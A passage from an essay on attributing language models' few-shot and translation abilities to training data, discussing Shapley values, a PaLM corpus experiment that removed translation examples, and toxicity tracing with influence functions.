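In the threshold case, where the ability requires any 1,000 of the 100,000 documents, every leave-one-out effect is zero, but the ability disappears completely once fewer than 1,000 documents remain. Each document's Shapley value is 1/100,000, because that is its chance of coming 1,000th in a random order. These values divide the credit fairly, but they don't predict the effect of removing some of the documents.

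In the gradual case, every document makes a difference, but one far too small to detect. Even if the loss varied by only 0.0001 between training runs, detecting the effect at twice its standard error would take about 320 million runs with the document and 320 million without it. By contrast, a single pair of runs would clearly show the effect of removing 90 per cent of the documents.

Removing 90 per cent of the documents does nearly five times as much harm as the sum of the single effects predicts, because each document matters more when fewer are left. With 10,000 documents remaining, removing one more does about 32 times as much harm as removing the first did. Influence functions also add up single effects, so their estimate would have the same error even if every individual score were exact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* makes the general point that summed document scores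 do not give the effect of a group.

If the loss starts at 1 when there are no useful documents, the shares in the gradual case are also about 630 times the leave-one-out effects. Both figures are correct. The share is larger because it includes what a document would have contributed if it had come early, when the model had little else to learn from.

Some documents are more useful than others, but even one that was 500 times as useful as the average would receive only about half a per cent of the credit among 100,000 documents. Even if a ranked list correctly puts a document first, that doesn't mean the document contributed much to the model's few-shot ability.

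### A narrower skill with a known source

The likely sources of few-shot translation are much easier to find. PaLM can translate, although its developers did not deliberately include translation examples in its training corpus. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations in that corpus. They used software to label the language of each token, then matched sentences in one language with sentences of similar meaning in another.

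The training texts included over 30 million translated sentence pairs across 44 languages, though only 0.34 per cent of the texts contained one. Some of these texts looked much like a translation prompt, with a sentence after "French:" and its translation after "English:", so ordinary web text can contain something close to demonstrations.

Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 51.2 million sequences each. In one version, they removed the 270,590 sequences that contained translations and substituted other text in two languages. The table gives the results for French, German, Spanish and Italian. BLEU and chrF measure how many short runs of words or characters a translation shares with a reference translation, and higher scores are better.

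| Model and direction | No demonstrations, full corpus | No demonstrations, translations removed | Five demonstrations, full corpus | Five demonstrations, translations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, into English (BLEU) | 12.5 | 5.1 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion, into English (BLEU) | 24.0 | 22.2 | 30.4 | 27.4 |
| 1 billion, out of English (chrF) | 15.7 | 16.4 | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| 8 billion, out of English (chrF) | 21.5 | 17.7 | 47.7 | 44.7 |

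Replacing half a per cent of the text therefore more than halved the smaller model's score for translating into English without demonstrations, though it can hardly have changed the average loss much. This also counts against a simple view on which abilities depend only on how low the pretraining loss is, since any text that lowered the loss equally would then do just as well. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a definition of this kind, which calls an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

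The effect was much weaker in the larger model, which may make better use of the translations and other clues that the filter missed. Even with nearly all non-English text removed, it scored 17.3 BLEU when translating into English without demonstrations. BLEU could also exaggerate the difference between the two sizes, because it rewards long runs of matching words and, as Schaeffer and colleagues show, can fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly.

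The results are better evidence about translation than about learning from demonstrations. Five demonstrations raised the larger model's score for translation out of English by about 26 points when it was trained on the full corpus and 27 points when it was trained without the translations. For translation into English, the benefit fell only from 6.4 to 5.2 points. Without the translations, the larger model was somewhat worse at translating but could still use demonstrations. In the smaller model, the benefit for translation out of English fell from 15 points to 2, perhaps because the model had no translation skill left for the demonstrations to bring out.

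Even for translation, the experiment links the ability to a type of document rather than to individual documents. If the 270,590 sequences contributed equally to the smaller model's 7.4-point drop in translation into English, each would account for about 0.00003 points. Translation is easier to attribute than few-shot ability in general because a filter can find the relevant text and that text is rare enough to remove.

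### Speed or outcome

Even though the corpus is redundant, individual documents may still affect how quickly a model acquires an ability, but not whether it does. The best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose Pythia models ended up with induction heads of similar strength whether the top-ranked sequences were left in, removed or repeated.

However, those small models then trained on more text of the same kinds. Removing a kind of text throughout training can change the outcome, as it did for translation in the smaller PaLM model.

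Muşat's experiments on following chains show how that could happen. In one set, 64 small models had to produce only the last item of a three-step chain, and all failed, however many layers they had. In another set, the models also had to produce every item along the way. Models with enough layers then learned even five-step chains, and always learned nearer items before more distant ones. The easier tasks evidently prepared the models for the harder ones. The tasks were artificial, and the amount of training was fixed, so the models in the first set might have succeeded with more training.

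But real training ends at some point, which makes it hard to separate how quickly a model learns an ability from whether it learns it at all. If an ability normally appears 95 per cent of the way through training, a 10 per cent delay means the finished model lacks it. The view therefore fits abilities that appear early, such as copying, much better than those that appear late.

### Larger and smaller units

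Another response is to attribute few-shot ability to kinds of documents. A kind can include enough documents that removing it has a measurable effect, and that effect can hold across runs. For example, models trained without worked arithmetic examples failed with all three random seeds.

The main difficulty is choosing the kinds of document. The headset article from OPT's corpus is a product review, a web page, a text with rare tokens and a text with repeated names, and only some of these descriptions may be relevant to its effect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* warns that a broad category can also conceal opposing effects. If half the code in a corpus helps and half does equal harm, removing all of it changes nothing.

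The best unit could even be smaller than a document. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* discusses Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Removing the top 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half of them reduced it by 33 per cent but worsened the model's perplexity by 21 per cent.

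The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words or odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries and looked for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, which made up about 2 per cent of the total. Penalising those tokens during pretraining cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters, without a comparable loss of fluency.

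Few-shot ability might also depend on short passages, such as the second phrase in a pair with similar templates. Toxic language is easy to recognise once a search has found it, but someone who finds a cluster of high-scoring tokens for few-shot ability may have no idea what the tokens have in common.

### Scores as a guide to useful data

Attribution scores could still be useful even if no single document contributes much to a few-shot ability. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* argues that they are valuable for suggesting properties of text that help a model learn. Researchers can test a property on new text and other models, whereas a ranking of documents applies only to the run that produced it. If the property helps in those tests too, they can build a filter that takes little compute and needs no further attribution.

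The position requires separate evidence for each claim. An attribution score can suggest that a document contributed, and reading the highest-scoring documents can suggest why. Showing that adding similar text would improve few-shot ability takes a training experiment. Even a successful experiment doesn't confirm the proposed explanation, because the added text may have helped for another reason.

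The paper's most detailed supporting example is the work on toxicity, where tokens chosen with the small model also worked for larger ones. For few-shot ability, the closest example is the synthetic data that Chen and colleagues used to speed up the formation of induction heads, but they did not test it on few-shot tasks.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation required. The toxicity experiment reused the same slice of text for every model, so it doesn't show that the property would carry over to a new corpus, or that the method would outperform a simple toxicity classifier once the computation used for the search is counted. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* reports no new experiments, but it states that its position would be refuted if criteria found through attribution did no better than perplexity filters or classifiers on new text, with the same total computation.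 For few-shot ability, such a comparison could show that a property is worth selecting for in the next model, but not that text with that property gave an earlier model its ability.
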